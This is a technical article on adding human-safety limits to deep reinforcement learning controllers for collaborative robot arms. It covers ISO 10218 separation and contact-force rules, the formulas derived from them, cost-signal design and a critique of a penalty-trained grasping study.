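# Building safety limits into deep reinforcement learning for collaborative robots

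## Cobots, collaborative operation and reinforcement learning

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot arm that works in a space people may share with it. Conventional industrial arms usually run behind a fence that keeps people out of reach. Without a fence, the control system must slow the arm, stop it or steer it away before it hurts someone. Engineers normally program such an arm by hand. Deep reinforcement learning instead produces a controller by training a neural network through trial and error, mostly in simulation. A training algorithm adjusts the network until the movements it produces score well. The score usually measures completed work. Safety must be either included in that score or enforced separately, and this choice determines how far people can rely on the resulting controller.

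Cobots are no longer rare. In a 2024 survey cited by EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, 10% of respondents in industry reported using one. Most cobots work alongside people on separate or successive tasks rather than collaborating closely with them, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by EU-OSHA.

A typical case, used as the example from here on, is a workbench arm that picks parts from a table and sets them down for a worker who assembles them beside it. The robot and the worker have a common goal but do different tasks. They reach over the same part of the table, and EU-OSHA notes that a person and a robot get in each other's way most often when both reach for the same object.

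### How the arm can hurt the worker, and what prevention costs

The most obvious hazard is that the arm could strike a worker's hand or head, for example by swinging towards the parts as the worker leans in. The severity of the injury depends on the force and speed of the impact and the surface that makes contact.

Clamping is worse. If the gripper comes down on a hand that lies on the table, the hand cannot move away. The standards call this constrained contact, and they call contact unconstrained when the body part can move away. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, cite a study in which critical skin injuries occurred at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part was free to move than when it was constrained.

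The damage a contact does also depends on the tool. A blunt gripper and a screwdriver bit do different damage at the same speed, and in the picking example the sharp edge may be on the part rather than the robot. Thumm and colleagues cite laboratory work on skin samples which suggests that the official limits for constrained contact are too high to prevent skin damage from sharp or edged shapes.

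Every way of avoiding these injuries takes time away from picking, whether the arm stops, slows down or detours around the worker. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm on a continuous pick-and-place loop for 15,000 seconds, with recorded human motion nearby. A conventional controller, which kept the arm on its planned path and only varied its speed, averaged 15% of the planned pace and finished 41 laps. A controller that let the arm leave that path finished 994 laps.

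That gap can't be attributed to stopping alone, because the two controllers also predicted the person's motion differently. Swerving took the arm in the 994-lap run well off its path, and Parma and colleagues warn that in a real factory such an arm may hit fixed equipment or confuse the operator. The run used a recording of a person, so it could not test whether the arm would confuse an operator.

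### Collaborative modes

Safety engineers have a small set of recognised ways to let a person and a moving robot share a space.

**Speed and separation monitoring (SSM)** keeps the robot and the worker apart by slowing and stopping the robot before a person can reach it. The simplest version is a light curtain around the workspace that stops the arm whenever someone crosses it. If sensors such as laser scanners, depth cameras or radar track the worker continuously, the arm can work closer to the worker by moving more slowly, and can resume as soon as the worker draws back. Thumm and colleagues describe versions that let the arm keep working with a person only about 0.2 m away. At the workbench, the arm would slow as the worker leans towards the parts, stop if a hand comes closer still, and resume once the hand withdraws.

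**Power and force limiting (PFL)** permits contact if its force, pressure or energy stays below a limit for the body part touched. For example, the arm may brush the worker's forearm and keep moving. In experiments that Thumm and colleagues cite, stopping the arm when it detects contact came too late to reduce the first spike of force much, so the arm must already be slow enough before contact. Most PFL methods therefore assume that contact is possible at any moment, which keeps the arm slow even when the worker is on the other side of the room. A method that cannot distinguish clamping from free contact must also assume clamping every time, which lowers the permitted speed further. Some designs switch between SSM and PFL according to how far away the person is.

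In **hand-guided control**, the worker moves the arm with a guidance device that carries an emergency stop, and the arm halts when the worker lets go. The arm makes no autonomous movements, so there is little for a learned controller to do. SSM and PFL are the modes that matter for reinforcement learning.

EU-OSHA includes a fourth method, monitored standstill, in which the arm stays powered but motionless while a person is in its space. In older papers it is called the safety-rated monitored stop. ANSI, the American standards body, lists the new name among the terminology changes in the US edition of the robot safety standard.

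That standard is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 covers the finished application and the cell around it. Revised versions of both parts appeared in 2025, after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The revision absorbed most of the detailed requirements for collaborative work, which had been in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066 of 2016.

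It also changed what the word "collaborative" applies to. The introduction to Part 2, which BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) reproduces for Britain, drops the term "collaborative robot" and explains: "Only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application." The application includes the arm, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. The same introduction contrasts a small harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. An arm that is safe beside a worker when it carries the tissues may not be safe when it carries the bolt.

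People still use "cobot" as shorthand, which is harmless as long as nobody takes it to mean a property of the arm itself. The distinction matters for a learned controller. The controller takes over the work of the task program, so it is part of what someone has to validate, along with the table, the gripper and the parts.

### Reinforcement learning in plain terms

Reinforcement learning treats control as a sequence of steps. At each step, the controller receives a description of the situation, the **state**, and chooses an **action**. The environment then enters a new state and returns a number, the **reward**. The rule that maps states to actions is the **policy**, and in deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. An **episode** is one attempt at the task from start to finish. Training consists of running many episodes and adjusting the network to increase the total reward.

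Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, offer a worked case close to the picking example. They simulate a six-jointed arm on a desk where a person is busy with a task of their own, animated from motion-capture recordings. The pieces are as follows:

- The state contains the arm's joint positions and velocities, the position it has to reach, the position of its tip, and where the person's wrists and head are relative to that tip.
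- An action is a nearby set of joint positions for the arm to move towards.
- The reward is 0 if the arm has reached its goal and −1 otherwise, so the policy scores best by getting there quickly.
- An episode ends when the arm reaches the goal, when there is a collision, or when time runs out.

Training maximises the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. The *return* from step $t$ is $R_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{i-t} r_i$, where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Because the return includes future rewards, a policy can in principle learn to give up a little reward now to avoid losing more later. For example, it might slow down early as the worker turns towards the table, and so avoid a full stop two seconds afterwards. This is the main attraction of reinforcement learning for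 a cobot. A conventional speed rule responds to where the worker is now and how fast the worker might approach, while a policy could learn the patterns of movement typical of the job.

Thumm and Althoff use two techniques that recur in this field. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that trains a policy to maximize both its reward and the randomness of its actions, so that it keeps exploring. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that stores each episode a second time with the position the arm reached recorded as its goal, so that failed attempts also provide examples of success.

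Such a trick is needed because the training involves so much failure. An arm that moves at random almost never picks up a box and puts it where it should go, so almost every reward is −1 and the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. Even with hindsight replay, Andrychowicz and colleagues could at first train their arm to pick and place only by starting half of the episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that putting some of the goals on the table instead of in the air was enough. They did all of this in simulation and then ran the trained policies on a physical arm without further tuning.

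Training in simulation is the obvious way to avoid the danger of trial and error. A policy early in training is close to random. Thumm and Althoff begin with purely random actions, and soft actor-critic is designed to keep favouring randomness. A collision in a simulator only requires a reset, but a collision with a real worker may break a finger. Thumm and Althoff call it irresponsible to apply plain reinforcement learning in places where people work.

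But a simulator only keeps people safe during training. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) distinguish safe exploration, which covers the actions a robot tries while it learns, from safe execution, which covers how the finished policy behaves in use, especially when conditions differ from those of training. A policy for the workbench has been trained only with simulated workers. A real worker may drop a part and lunge for it, and training episodes without accidents, however many, don't show what the network will output then.

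### Three places to put a safety limit

Suppose the gripper must not move fast when a worker's hand is near. An engineer can write this limit into the reward, impose it as a constraint on training, or enforce it with a filter outside the policy.

The engineer can build the safety limit into the reward by subtracting points whenever the arm breaks it. This can make violations rarer, but it does not guarantee that any particular movement will stay within the limit. The policy is still trained to maximise a single number that trades speed against safety, and Thumm and Althoff argue that no such trade-off is right for every situation.

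Small choices in the scoring matter too. They regard a separate penalty for collisions as not strictly necessary in their set-up, since a collision ends the episode. But on a plain sum of their rewards, an episode that ends in a collision after 10 steps scores −10, which is better than the −100 for an episode that runs for 100 steps without reaching the goal.

Engineers can also build the safety limit into **a constraint on training**. They define a **cost**, separate from the reward, that counts or measures violations. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays under a budget. This problem is called a constrained Markov decision process. If training succeeds, violations stay within the budget *on average*, under conditions like those of training. This improves on a penalty whose effect nobody can predict, because the engineer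 directly sets how much violation to tolerate, but a single bad movement can still occur. Thumm and Althoff acknowledge that some methods of this kind reach very low numbers of violations, but object that none can guarantee safety at all times.

A safety filter outside the policy checks each action before or while the arm carries it out, and changes the action if it is unsafe. It can guarantee that the limit holds at every step, whatever the network outputs, as long as the filter's assumptions hold. In Thumm and Althoff's version, called a shield, the policy might issue a new target 5 times a second while the shield checks the motion 250 times a second. The arm keeps moving only if a verified way to stop remains available; otherwise it brakes.

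Thumm and Althoff assume that no part of the worker moves faster than a stated speed and that the sensors locate the worker to within a known error. If either assumption is false, their proof no longer applies. The shield ensures that the arm is at rest before a collision could happen, but the worker can still walk into the stationary arm.

An engineer can put safety limits in more than one of these places. A filter paired with a poor policy may be safe but nearly useless, because the arm keeps moving toward the worker and the filter keeps stopping it. Penalties or constraints in training can lower the intervention rate (the share of control steps in which the filter overrides the policy) and recover some of the lost picking time, while the filter still provides the safety guarantee.

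## Turning safety limits into quantities a learner can use

A penalty, a training constraint and a filter all depend on a number that a program can compute at every control step. For speed and separation monitoring (SSM), ISO 10218 sets a distance to keep, and for power and force limiting (PFL), it lists the forces, pressures and energies that a body part may receive. To get such a number, the engineer has to convert these into limits on the arm's motion.

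### A speed limit from a separation distance

Suppose the gripper approaches the worker at speed $v$ from a distance $d_0$, and a stop signal arrives now. The arm keeps its speed for a reaction time $T_r$ and then brakes at a constant deceleration $a_s$, so it covers $vT_r + v^2/(2a_s)$ before it comes to rest. The stop takes $T_r + v/a_s$ seconds, and the worker may walk towards the arm at speed $v_h$ the whole time. If a margin $C$ has to remain at the end, the fastest permissible approach satisfies

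$$d_0 - \left(vT_r + \frac{v^2}{2a_s}\right) - v_h\left(T_r + \frac{v}{a_s}\right) = C.$$

This is a quadratic equation in $v$. The root that matters is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a_sT_r)^2 - 2a_s(C - d_0)} - a_sT_r - v_h.$$

Parma and colleagues give this as the classical SSM rule. Their simulation used it in the conventional controller that finished 41 laps. They set $C$ to 0.25 m, $T_r$ to 0.15 s, $a_s$ to 2.5 m/s² and $v_h$ to 1.6 m/s. These values give the following limits.

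| Distance now | Allowed speed | Time to stop | Worker covers | Arm covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 0.36 m |
| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s | 0.38 s | 0.60 m | 0.15 m |
| 0.6 m | 0.13 m/s | 0.20 s | 0.33 m | 0.02 m |
| 0.49 m | 0 | 0.15 s | 0.24 m | 0 |

At 0.49 m, the margin and the worker's movement during the reaction time use up the whole gap, so the arm must already be at rest. Below that distance, the formula returns a negative number, which the program should replace with zero.

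The formula works only if $v_h$ is positive when the worker approaches. Parma and colleagues define it that way, but the sentence that introduces the formula has $v_h < 0$. An engineer who followed that sentence and entered −1.6 would permit 3.2 m/s at 0.49 m.

If $v_h$ is the worker's measured speed instead of a constant 1.6 m/s, the arm can't always keep to the limit. With the worker standing still 0.6 m away, the formula allows 1.0 m/s. If the worker then lunges at 1.6 m/s, the limit drops at once to 0.13 m/s, and the arm can't slow down that quickly. With $v_h$ fixed at 1.6 m/s, an arm that is within its limit and brakes on command stays within it, as long as nobody moves faster than that. Using measured speed can also cause an error when the worker walks away, because $v_h$ is then negative and the two may be closest partway through the stop, while the formula only constrains the gap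 at the end.

Parma and colleagues also measure the worker's acceleration and predict the smallest gap during the stop. Even so, in their test on a real arm, the predicted gap was sometimes below the margin while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the arm could not reverse quickly enough. They suggest a larger $C$ to allow for errors in the measured motion.

The 1.6 m/s figure is also somewhat questionable. In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) describe it as the default walking speed in ISO/TS 15066, but Thumm and colleagues apply it to every body part. A hand grabbing at a falling object may well move faster than a person walks.

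### Sensor error and delay

The standard works in the opposite direction, from the robot's speed to a protective separation distance. Svarny and colleagues calculated this distance for a KUKA arm moving at up to 1 m/s. The worker's walking contributed 0.85 m, the arm's reaction time 0.10 m and its braking 0.22 m, for a total of 1.17 m. The standard's sum also includes how far a body part can reach into the sensed area before the sensor detects it, and the errors in the worker's and robot's positions. In the speed formula, the margin $C$ has to cover all of these unless the engineer subtracts them from the distance first. Annex L, which covers this calculation, is normative in the 2025 edition of Part 2, according to ISO's (2025) contents list, so anyone who claims conformity has to follow it.

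Subtracting the errors from the distance is the cleaner method. If a camera locates the worker to within $\delta$, and its reading is $\Delta t$ seconds old, the true distance could be as small as

$$d_0 = d_{\text{measured}} - \delta - v_h\,\Delta t.$$

For example, an error of 5 cm and a delay of 0.1 s together remove 0.21 m from the measured distance. If that distance is 1.0 m, the allowed speed falls from 0.56 to 0.35 m/s. This calculation assumes that the program compares an old reading of the worker's position with the arm's current position. If both positions are old, the arm's movement during the delay must also be subtracted. An engineer who has already included the sensor's delay in $T_r$ should not subtract it again.

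The guarantee needs upper bounds on the measurement error and the delay, not typical values, and Thumm and colleagues assume such bounds for both. Svarny and colleagues set the error in the worker's position to zero and referred to their allowance for body size instead, so no term covered the depth camera's own error. They state that their camera was not safety-rated.

Their software also discarded any body-part detection with less than 60% confidence, since many of these were false alarms. This is sensible for a demonstration, but hazardous if the program takes a missing detection to mean that the worker is absent. When the arm blocks the camera's view of a hand, the distance to that hand becomes unknown, so the program should lower the speed limit rather than remove it. It can keep the hand's last known position and let the possible error grow at $v_h$ until the hand reappears.

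### Contact limits and reflected mass

The contact limits used in PFL come from measurements of pain. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German accident insurers (DGUV), describes a project with the University of Mainz that mapped pain thresholds by pressing a small plunger against the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that 100 healthy adults took part and that the map covers 29 regions of the body. These thresholds are for slow, sustained pressure. For impacts shorter than half a second, the standard allows at least twice the force.

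A controller can't wait for the force to appear, so it needs a limit on the motion before contact. Zanella and colleagues derive one from a simple model. The robot is a mass $m_R$, the body part is a mass $m_H$ at rest, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness $k$. The arm arrives at speed $v$ and compresses the spring until both masses move at the same speed. The force peaks at that moment, and the energy in the spring must not exceed what the tissue can take at its maximum force $F_{\max}$:

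$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_Rm_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2 \le \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}.$$

If the worker's hand is trapped against the table, it cannot recoil, so it acts as if it had infinite mass. The left side then becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}m_Rv^2$, the robot's ordinary kinetic energy. Comparing that energy with the limit is therefore correct for a clamped hand and conservative for a free one. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 has no separate equation for clamping, and they recommend using the ordinary kinetic energy for that case.

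The mass $m_R$ is not the weight of the arm. It is the **reflected mass**, the mass that someone would feel on pushing the arm at the point of contact in a given direction. It depends on the arm's posture. For a push along the unit vector $u$, with the joints at angles $q$,

$$m_u(q) = \left(u^\top J(q)M(q)^{-1}J(q)^\top u\right)^{-1},$$

where $M$ describes the inertia of the joints and $J$ converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. A fully stretched arm gives way easily to a sideways push. Along its own length it can hardly move at all, so its reflected mass in that direction is very large.

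ISO/TS 15066 gives a simple estimate of reflected mass, which is the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which this estimate was often too high, which slows the robot unnecessarily, but failed to capture some hazardous local effects. By the same model, the speed limit is too high in any posture where the true reflected mass exceeds the estimate.

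Svarny and colleagues used the shortcut for an arm with 23.9 kg of moving mass, so $m_R$ was about 12 kg. For contact with the chest over 1 cm², they obtained a limit of 0.50 m/s and ran the robot at 0.42 m/s. The tolerable force is the tolerable pressure times the contact area, so halving the area also halves the permitted speed.

### Energy limits by body part and tool

Thumm and colleagues express the contact limits as energies in joules. They distinguish four shapes that might hit the worker and list separate values for clamped and free body parts.

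| Shape and contact | Hand | Lower arm | Upper arm | Chest | Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt, clamped or free | 0.49 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| Wedge, clamped | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wedge, free | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Edge, clamped | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Edge, free | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Sheet, clamped | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
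| Sheet, free | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |

In one of their experiments, the arm had a reflected mass of 4.26 kg at the contact point. If we assume for simplicity that this mass stays constant, $E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ converts any entry into a speed limit. The 0.49 J limit for a blunt contact with the hand allows about 0.48 m/s, while the 0.02 J limit for an edge that clamps the hand allows about 0.10 m/s. The arm must therefore move at about a fifth of the blunt-contact speed when it lowers a sharp-edged part towards a hand on the table.

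The program chooses between the clamped and the free values by checking whether clamping is possible. Thumm and colleagues rule clamping out if the body part cannot be touching the table or another fixed object, if the gap between the robot and that object is wider than the body part, or if the robot is moving away from the object. They use similar tests to check whether a hand could be caught between two links of the arm. If the program can't rule clamping out, it uses the clamped values.

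A wedge may strike a free hand with 2.0 J, about four times the 0.49 J allowed for a blunt surface. This difference looks wrong because the two values come from different kinds of research. The blunt values are based on the onset of pain, while the sharp values come from studies of skin damage, for which Thumm and colleagues assume that human skin behaves like the skin of an animal's dew claw. A worker will feel pain from a wedge long before it reaches 2.0 J, so it is safer to use the smaller of the blunt and sharp values, which here is 0.49 J.

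According to Svarny and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 permits no contact between a moving robot and a person's head, so they stopped their robot arm whenever the head came within a set distance. A learner's safety limit should also treat the head separately, using the SSM formula for the head and the energy limits for the rest of the body.

All these limits also assume that the worker doesn't push into the robot. In the two-mass model, a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg that hits a stationary arm of 4.26 kg at 1.6 m/s puts about 0.67 J into the tissue, which exceeds the blunt limit. Thumm and colleagues therefore compare only the robot's own energy with the limit. A training cost should do the same, or it will penalize the policy for events that no action could have prevented.

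Thumm and colleagues took the blunt values, and those for free contact with the face, from the 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2. These values probably match the finished standard, because Zanella and colleagues report that its Annex M kept the contact methods of the 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 unchanged, and they treat the two documents as equivalent on these limits. But they did not compare the finished standard with the draft, so anyone responsible for a real cell should take the values from Annex M itself.

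Annex M is only informative, but Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, count the clause on power and force limiting among the binding requirements. The designer must therefore limit the contact, with the published numbers as guidance on how far. Thumm and colleagues found no ISO standard with force limits for the sharp shapes.

### Why 0.25 m/s is not a safe default

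Many engineers know the 250 mm/s limit from the robot standards, so it is an obvious candidate for a learner's speed limit. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition makes reduced speed a mandatory safety function, capped at 250 mm/s. By default, the control system must enforce this cap to performance level d, a grade of reliability for safety functions.

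At 0.25 m/s, an arm with a reflected mass of 4.26 kg has about 0.13 J of kinetic energy. This is well within the blunt limit for a hand, but it is more than six times the limit for a clamping edge and exceeds the 0.11 J limit for the face. At the same speed, an arm with a reflected mass above about 16 kg exceeds even the blunt limit for the hand. Thumm and colleagues read the draft standard as treating any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, and they reject that rule for heavy robots and sharp tools.

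The standard defines a low-risk robot by its mass and force as well as its speed. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) lists three conditions for the new Class I: at most 10 kg of moving mass, at most 50 N of force, and at most 250 mm/s at the tool centre point, a reference point at the tip of the tool. A robot has to meet all three by construction, without help from its safety functions. The speed condition applies only to the tool centre point, and an arm with seven joints can hold that point still while its elbow swings out to the side.

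### Checking the whole arm against the whole worker

A limit on the gripper alone offers little protection because the robot's elbow can also hit the worker. Such a limit does not train the policy to keep the other links away, so the forearm can push the worker aside while the recorded violations stay at zero. Svarny and colleagues state that considering only the end effector is not enough. Thumm and colleagues check every robot link against every body part, and the worst pair determines the result. Averaging over the pairs would hide one dangerous contact among dozens of harmless ones.

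For SSM, Parma and colleagues calculate the distance between each point on the arm and each point on the body, and the component of each point's velocity along the line between them. Their camera software tracks 18 body points. With seven points on the arm, for example, there are 126 pairs, and the speed formula is evaluated once for each.

However, tracking a point on the body, such as the wrist, does not show how far the body extends beyond it, for example to the fingertips. Svarny and colleagues assign each part of the human body and the robot to its nearest tracked point, then extend the stopping distance by the distance from that point to the farthest part assigned to it. For the pairs they list, this lengthened the stopping distance from 1.17 m to between 1.28 and 1.38 m.

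A clamping test that compares the space under the gripper with the thickness of one hand will miss two hands on top of each other. To cover this case, Thumm and colleagues treat body parts that may be touching as one, with their combined thickness and the lowest of their energy limits.

The limits also have to change with the task. When a blunt gripper picks up a part with a sharp edge, the shape that can hit the worker changes, and so does the moving mass. The program must update both at the moment of the grasp.

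### What the policy must observe

A policy can learn to respect a limit only if its inputs contain what the limit depends on. The state in Thumm and Althoff's worked case includes the positions of the worker's wrists and head, which show whether a hand is close. To distinguish an approaching hand from a retreating one, the policy also needs the hand's velocity or its last few positions. If the arm handles different parts, the inputs must also identify the part it is holding. Otherwise, the permitted energy may drop from 0.49 to 0.02 J with nothing in the inputs to explain it.

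It also helps to give the network the results of the safety calculation, such as the currently allowed speed and the ratio of the arm's energy to its limit, so that it doesn't have to learn the formula from examples. These inputs must come from the same delayed and imperfect measurements that the real cell will provide. A policy trained on the simulated worker's exact position will react to movements that a real camera has not yet reported. The simulator can still use the true positions to calculate the cost during training, because the cost is meant to record what actually happened.

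### Designing the cost signal

A cell that combines SSM and PFL allows the arm either to stop in time or to touch the worker gently. The cost should therefore record a violation for a pair only if the arm fails both checks, with the head as the exception. Adding two separate costs will penalise contacts that the standard permits, and the policy will learn to stay away from the table.

The next choice is between a binary and a graded cost. A binary cost is 1 if any pair is in violation and 0 otherwise. It is easy to interpret because its total is a count. But it is the same for an arm that exceeds its limit by 0.01 m/s as for one that exceeds it by 1 m/s, and it doesn't show the learner which direction leads back to safety. A graded cost measures the size of the breach. For contact, excess energy is a better measure than excess speed, because doubling the speed quadruples the energy.

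The function that Parma and colleagues use in their controller would provide a graded cost for separation. It is the smallest distance predicted during a worst-case stop, minus the margin $C$, so a value of −0.1 means that the worker could end up 10 cm inside the margin. The cost should be the size of any negative value and zero otherwise. If positive values also entered the sum, time spent far from the worker could offset a dangerous approach.

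A graded cost also has a weakness, because many trivial breaches can add up to the same total as one serious breach. A reasonable compromise is to train on the graded cost and also record the binary count and the worst single breach.

The engineer must also decide how often to count a violation. If every step in violation adds a cost, a long violation adds more to the total than a short one, so training favors policies that end violations sooner. However, the total then depends on the control rate. A violation that lasts 0.2 s counts once at 5 steps per second and 50 times at 250. Multiplying each cost by the length of the step removes this effect and gives the total in seconds.

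Checking safety limits only when the policy acts, 5 times per second, is too coarse. An arm moving at 1 m/s and a worker approaching it at 1.6 m/s close 0.52 m between checks, so an entire collision could go undetected. The simulator should check at its own, much finer time step and pass the worst value to the learner.

A per-episode cost is 1 if any violation occurs during the episode and 0 otherwise. Its average is the share of episodes with at least one violation, which an approver can understand. The cost is a poor signal to learn from because it doesn't show which action was at fault, and violations after the first add nothing to it. It can also make a lax budget look strict. If each episode is a 10-second pick, a budget of one episode with a violation in every hundred allows about 29 such episodes in an eight-hour shift.

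## Writing safety into the reward as penalties

The simplest way to use a cost signal is to subtract it from the reward. At each step the learner receives

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - \sum_i w_i\,c_{i,t},$$

where $c_{i,t}$ is the cost of breaking limit $i$ at step $t$ and $w_i$ is a weight that the engineer chooses. Any standard training algorithm can maximise this sum without modification, which is much of its appeal.

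### The weight as an exchange rate

Because the reward combines work and safety in one number, each penalty's weight determines how much work offsets a violation. Suppose the workbench arm loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, as in the reward that Thumm and Althoff use, and acts five times a second. A penalty of 10 points per violation then equals ten steps, or 2 seconds. Leaving discounting aside, the best policy under this reward breaks the limit whenever a violation saves more than 2 seconds. With a larger weight, a violation must save more time, but the best policy still breaks the limit when the saving is large enough.

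Rare accidents are harder to prevent with penalties, because training multiplies each penalty by its probability. Suppose a collision loses the robot 1,000 points, and a shortcut past the worker's hand saves one second, worth 5 points. The shortcut raises the expected reward as long as it causes a collision less than once in 200 attempts. If the robot takes it on every pick, at one pick every 10 seconds, it could average up to 14 collisions in an eight-hour shift and still come out ahead.

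*Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots* (Abbas, Mehak and colleagues, 2024) lists the reward weights used to train an arm to grasp a cube. A successful grasp earned 5 points and exceeding a joint-speed limit deducted 0.5, so ten speed violations cancelled one grasp. Hitting the work cell deducted 5 points, but hitting an obstacle deducted only 0.5. If the obstacle were a worker's forearm, ten blows to it would cancel the reward for one grasp. The paper also lists a second grip reward of 10 points without explaining it. If the arm earns both rewards for the same grasp, it takes 30 speed violations to cancel them.

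A violation's effect on the total reward depends on more than the listed weights, because this reward also subtracts the distance to the cube at every step. If the distance is in metres, an arm half a metre away loses 0.5 points per step, so a speed violation at that distance increases the total reward if it saves more than one step. Hitting the work cell loses 5 points but also ends the episode, whereas eleven more steps at half a metre would lose 5.5 points. A policy that makes no progress towards the cube can therefore score higher by crashing early.

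Discounting also changes how many violations a grasp can offset. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, a 5-point grasp 100 steps ahead is worth about 1.8 points now, so fewer than four immediate speed violations cancel it. Just before the grasp, it takes nearly ten. With the same weights, a grasp therefore offsets the most violations when the gripper is closest to the part, where the worker's hand is also likely to be.

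### Earlier attempts to train on the standards

Researchers had tried to bring the robot standards into training before Abbas and colleagues did. In *An actor-critic strategy for a safe and efficient human robot collaboration*, Gabrielli and Secchi (2021) used deep reinforcement learning to integrate the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into the robot's control. An actor-critic method trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate the reward that will follow. They were concerned with output, arguing that a robot becomes conservative and inefficient if the control action does not properly account for the requirements. They report validating the approach experimentally.

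Abbas and colleagues divide safe learning methods into those that change the goal of the optimisation, as penalties do, and those that change the learning process. They cite *Towards safe human-robot collaboration using deep reinforcement learning* (El-Shamouty, Wu and colleagues, 2020) to support this division.

A reward must also be based on something measurable. *Open Problems and Modern Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reviews a reward design for a robot that must reach a target beside a person's arm. The program models the arm as one capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, and the robot as four capsules. It locates the person's joints with a depth camera and the robot's joints from its kinematics, then calculates the distance between the arm and the robot. The robot uses that distance to avoid the arm.

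### A grasping arm trained with six penalties

Abbas and colleagues compared two rewards on a UR5 arm. The plain reward consisted of the grasp reward, the distance to the cube and a small penalty for failed grasps. The safety-driven version added six penalties:

- exceeding a joint-speed limit
- colliding with the work cell
- colliding with the cube
- colliding with an obstacle
- moving faster than 250 mm/s during a collision
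- requesting a position for which the program could not find valid joint angles.

Both policies were trained with *truncated quantile critics*, an algorithm that estimates a range of possible returns and discards the highest estimates, because learners tend to overestimate future reward. Training took about 2.2 million simulated steps, which ran in 8.3 hours for the plain policy and 9 hours for the penalised one. A harder version of the task, with a fixed bar in the way, took about 6.5 million steps. The policies then ran on a real arm without further training, in 20 tests with the cube or the obstacle in random positions.

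Some safety measures were outside the reward. The controller ignored commands that exceeded the joint-speed limit, so a recorded speed violation may be an ignored command rather than a fast movement. A collision with the work cell or a force above 100 N ended the episode.

The table gives violations per episode and success as a share of tests.

| Measure | Simulated, plain | Simulated, penalised | Real, plain | Real, penalised |
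|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without obstacle** | | | | |
| Successful grasps | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Grasps without a violation | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Collisions | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Speed violations | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Speed during collision (m/s) | 0.44 | 0.23 | – | – |
| Force during collision (N) | – | – | 34.9 | 37.1 |
| **With fixed bar** | | | | |
| Successful grasps | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
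| Grasps without a violation | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Collisions | 1.55 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Obstacle collisions | 17.5 | 14.2 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Speed violations | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 2.05 |
| Speed during collision (m/s) | 0.26 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Force during collision (N) | – | – | 24.1 | 32.0 |

The simulated and real columns measure slightly different things. The simulated tests ran after every 25 training episodes, so their averages include results from early policies that could barely grasp. The real tests used only trained policies. On the real arm without the bar, the collision count also includes contact with the cube.

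The abstract reports an improvement of 16.5% in simulation and 2.5% on the real arm. These figures are percentage-point gains in the share of grasps without a violation, averaged over the two tasks. In simulation, the gains were 6 points without the bar and 27 with it. On the real arm, there was no gain without the bar and a gain of 5 points with it.

In the real tests, the penalised policy made only one more grasp free of violations than the plain policy. Each made three without the bar, but with it the penalised policy made one and the plain policy none. (The fractions for the bar fit 19 runs rather than the stated 20.) One success in 19 runs is compatible with a true success rate between about 0.1% and 26%, and no successes with any rate up to about 18%, so the test can't show which policy is better at grasping safely.

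The penalties may have helped the real arm avoid the bar. Obstacle collisions fell from six to one over the 19 runs, and other collisions from 14 to eight. But the plain reward did not penalize collisions at all, so this only shows that some penalty for them is better than none. Abbas and colleagues also added all six penalties at once, so it is impossible to tell which made the difference.

Speed violations, by contrast, were almost equal in number for the two policies in simulation, but on the real arm the penalised policy had five times as many as the plain one without the bar and almost eight times as many with it. The penalised policy also collided with more force on the real arm, even though the penalties had roughly halved the speed during collisions in simulation without the bar. With the penalties, the average real collision force rose from 34.9 to 37.1 N without the bar and from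 24.1 to 32.0 N with it.

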